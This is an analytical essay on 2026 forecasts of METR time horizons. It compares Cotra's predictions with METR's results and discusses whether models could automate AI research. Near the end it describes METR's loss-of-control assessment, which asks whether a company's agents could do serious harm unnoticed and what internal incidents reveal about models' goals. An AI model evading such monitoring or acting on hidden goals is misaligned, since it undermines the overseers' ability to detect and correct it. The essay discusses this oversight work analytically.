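On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra thought the recent trend might be faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

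Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress. If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in early February, it would reach about 78 hours by the end of December, so her new guess requires slightly faster growth.

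She also questioned whether very long horizons mean much. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are really collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thought this probably would not work fully, since people who share a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. If it works even partly, though, a forecast based on steady doubling could greatly underestimate what models can do beyond a certain point.

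METR published results on harder tasks on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Cotra's January median nearly matched the new result, and her revision was far above it. However, the revision was about tasks like those in METR's earlier set, and the new set includes much longer and more open-ended work. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have led to about 74 hours by November 20, nearly three times the best result on the new tasks. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the same growth rate would have led to about 33 hours. Either the new tasks are harder for models than their length suggests,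 or the 12-hour estimate was too high, or both.

METR could narrow this down by running older models, including Opus 4.6, on the new tasks. Without that comparison, neither of Cotra's forecasts can be scored fairly. Her experience is also a reason to be careful about revising a forecast after a single surprising result, especially when the result has such a wide interval.

### Models beyond 20 hours

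A public model has now reached 27 hours, so we can also partly test METR's judgement about 20 hours. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, in observations dated September 23, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In November 2025, METR had argued that a tenfold speed-up would require close to full automation of engineering. If Mythos 5.2 probably could not automate all of AI research, the much weaker models of April 2026 almost certainly could not either. METR's judgement about that threat therefore looks right for the period it covered.

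The tests also still favour the kind of work models do best. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system would need this kind of judgement to run a research programme by itself, and a horizon based on checkable tasks does not measure it.

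Data from inside companies suggest that the gap between tests and real work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly by METR, so errors in that conversion could account for part of the gap. The direction of the gap still supports METR's assumption in 2025 that test results overstate what models can do in practice.

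METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is less reassuring. It found that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress. This doesn't settle whether researchers there had become ten times as productive, because output can rise much faster than progress. METR also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

METR now relies less on extrapolating a single score. It based its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and one test in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining how much AI is speeding up a company's research, whether its agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and what its internal incidents reveal about its models'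 goals.

These methods assess the danger more directly than a time horizon does, but they depend on access that the company controls, and outsiders can't repeat them. The 2025 argument was easier to check because METR had published a number, a date and a reason. In March 2026, when METR's November forecast still had more than a month left to run, Cotra wrote that she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to show that automated AI research would not come soon.
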